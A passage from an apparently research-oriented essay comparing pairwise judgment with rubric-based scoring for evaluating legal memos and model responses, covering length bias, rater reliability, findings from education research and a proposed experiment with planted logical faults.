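The lawyers may have had good reason to prefer some of the longer texts, since Claude's new versions could contain more useful analysis and thoroughness matters in legal work. Yet a larger difference in length did not clearly strengthen the preference. In the original study, the higher level won 64.0% of comparisons with the smallest length gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest. The lawyers may have responded more to which text was longer than to how much it added.

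The seven lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.6% for the three with three years or less. The senior lawyers may have been worse at spotting the intended quality, or less impressed by length. With such small groups, the difference could also be due to chance.

The criteria may partly explain why scoring did poorly. On the minority of criteria where two texts received different scores, the higher-level text got more points in only 53% to 57% of cases. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria matched one of the six intended qualities, predominantly completeness. A list that mostly checks whether a memo mentions the right provisions will miss differences in the quality of its reasoning about them.

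Newer models show an even larger gap between the methods. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level in 89.0% of free comparisons, but scored it higher by criteria only 46.5% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 85.2% and 44.6%. The free-comparison figures are hard to interpret because a preference for longer responses would also produce them.

Scoring could also penalize length. GPT-5.4 gave the intermediate texts 9.4 points on average and deducted 1.9, while it gave the excellent texts 10.3 and deducted 3.0. The excellent texts, which were longer, earned more points but contained more for the judge to penalize, so their final scores were slightly lower.

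### Evidence from marking essays

Researchers in education were comparing these methods long before language models could write essays. They use the term "comparative judgment" for ranking work through pairwise choices. According to *JudgmentBench*, the practice builds on the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's observation, published in 1927, that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one alone.

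Later studies found that comparing essays was more reliable than marking them with rubrics and took less mental effort. Comparison also captured qualities that are hard to specify in advance, such as depth and persuasiveness. When novice and experienced raters compared second-language texts, their judgments were similarly reliable and valid.

Rubrics can also produce high agreement by narrowing what raters pay attention to. Neither way of reaching agreement guarantees that raters are judging the intended quality. Researchers sometimes check this against an outside standard. For example, they have compared judgments of mathematical work with conventional examination marks. No such standard exists for an open question such as whether a city should make its buses free.

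Reliability in this research usually describes the final ranking, which draws on many judgments, rather than how often two people agree about a pair. When two lawyers compared the same levels on the same task, usually in different versions of the texts, their preferences matched only 55.3% of the time. The pooled comparisons still put the levels almost exactly in the intended order, so the low agreement alone was not a reason to discard the data. Pooling removed the lawyers' individual errors but kept any preferences they shared, including any preference for length.

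### The missing comparison

ReportLogic's reviewers agreed more with criteria, while the lawyers did better without them. The two findings do not conflict, because the studies compared different things:

| | One text at a time | Two texts side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **Without criteria** | Neither study | *JudgmentBench*'s free comparisons; ReportLogic without a rubric |
| **With criteria** | *JudgmentBench*'s scores | ReportLogic with definitions or items |

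In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers who worked without criteria also had a second text to compare, so the result may mean that comparing is easier than scoring, that those criteria were poor, or both. Zhao and colleagues kept the comparison and changed only the criteria, but they measured whether people agreed with one another and had no independently known winner. A designer can therefore accept both results and have reviewers compare two texts with criteria in front of them. *JudgmentBench* suggests this combination for future work.

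Nobody seems to have tested whether criteria help people find a known difference in logic when they compare two texts. RubricBench came close, but its reviewers always had criteria, written either by experts or by a model. Wu and Aji also came close in 2023, when they had people compare answers with planted errors, first with a single verdict and then with separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language.

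The separate verdicts did not help the crowdworkers. Even on accuracy, they rated short answers with major factual errors almost the same as short correct ones (955 and 963). Experts were better at finding the errors but still missed some. Reviewers may have to look up facts to catch such errors, whereas they can see a missing warrant in the text if they know to look for it. Criteria might therefore help more with logic than they did with accuracy, but the study cannot show this.

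The experiment with response B could fill the gap if it randomly assigned reviewers to three groups. The first would compare the responses freely, the second would use fixed definitions of the dimensions, and the third would use items written from the query alone, so that no item could point to the planted fault. All three groups would give an overall verdict, but the second and third would first give a separate verdict on each criterion. Half the damaged responses would be longer than their rivals and half shorter, so that a preference for length would not be mistaken for skill.

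If criteria help reviewers judge the logic, the groups that use them should penalize the damaged versions more in their overall verdicts and reward the padded ones less. If those groups agree more often but miss just as many faults as the free-comparison group, the criteria would have made reviewers more consistent but not more accurate. If the free-comparison group finds the most faults, that would suggest the criteria drew reviewers' attention away from the faults.
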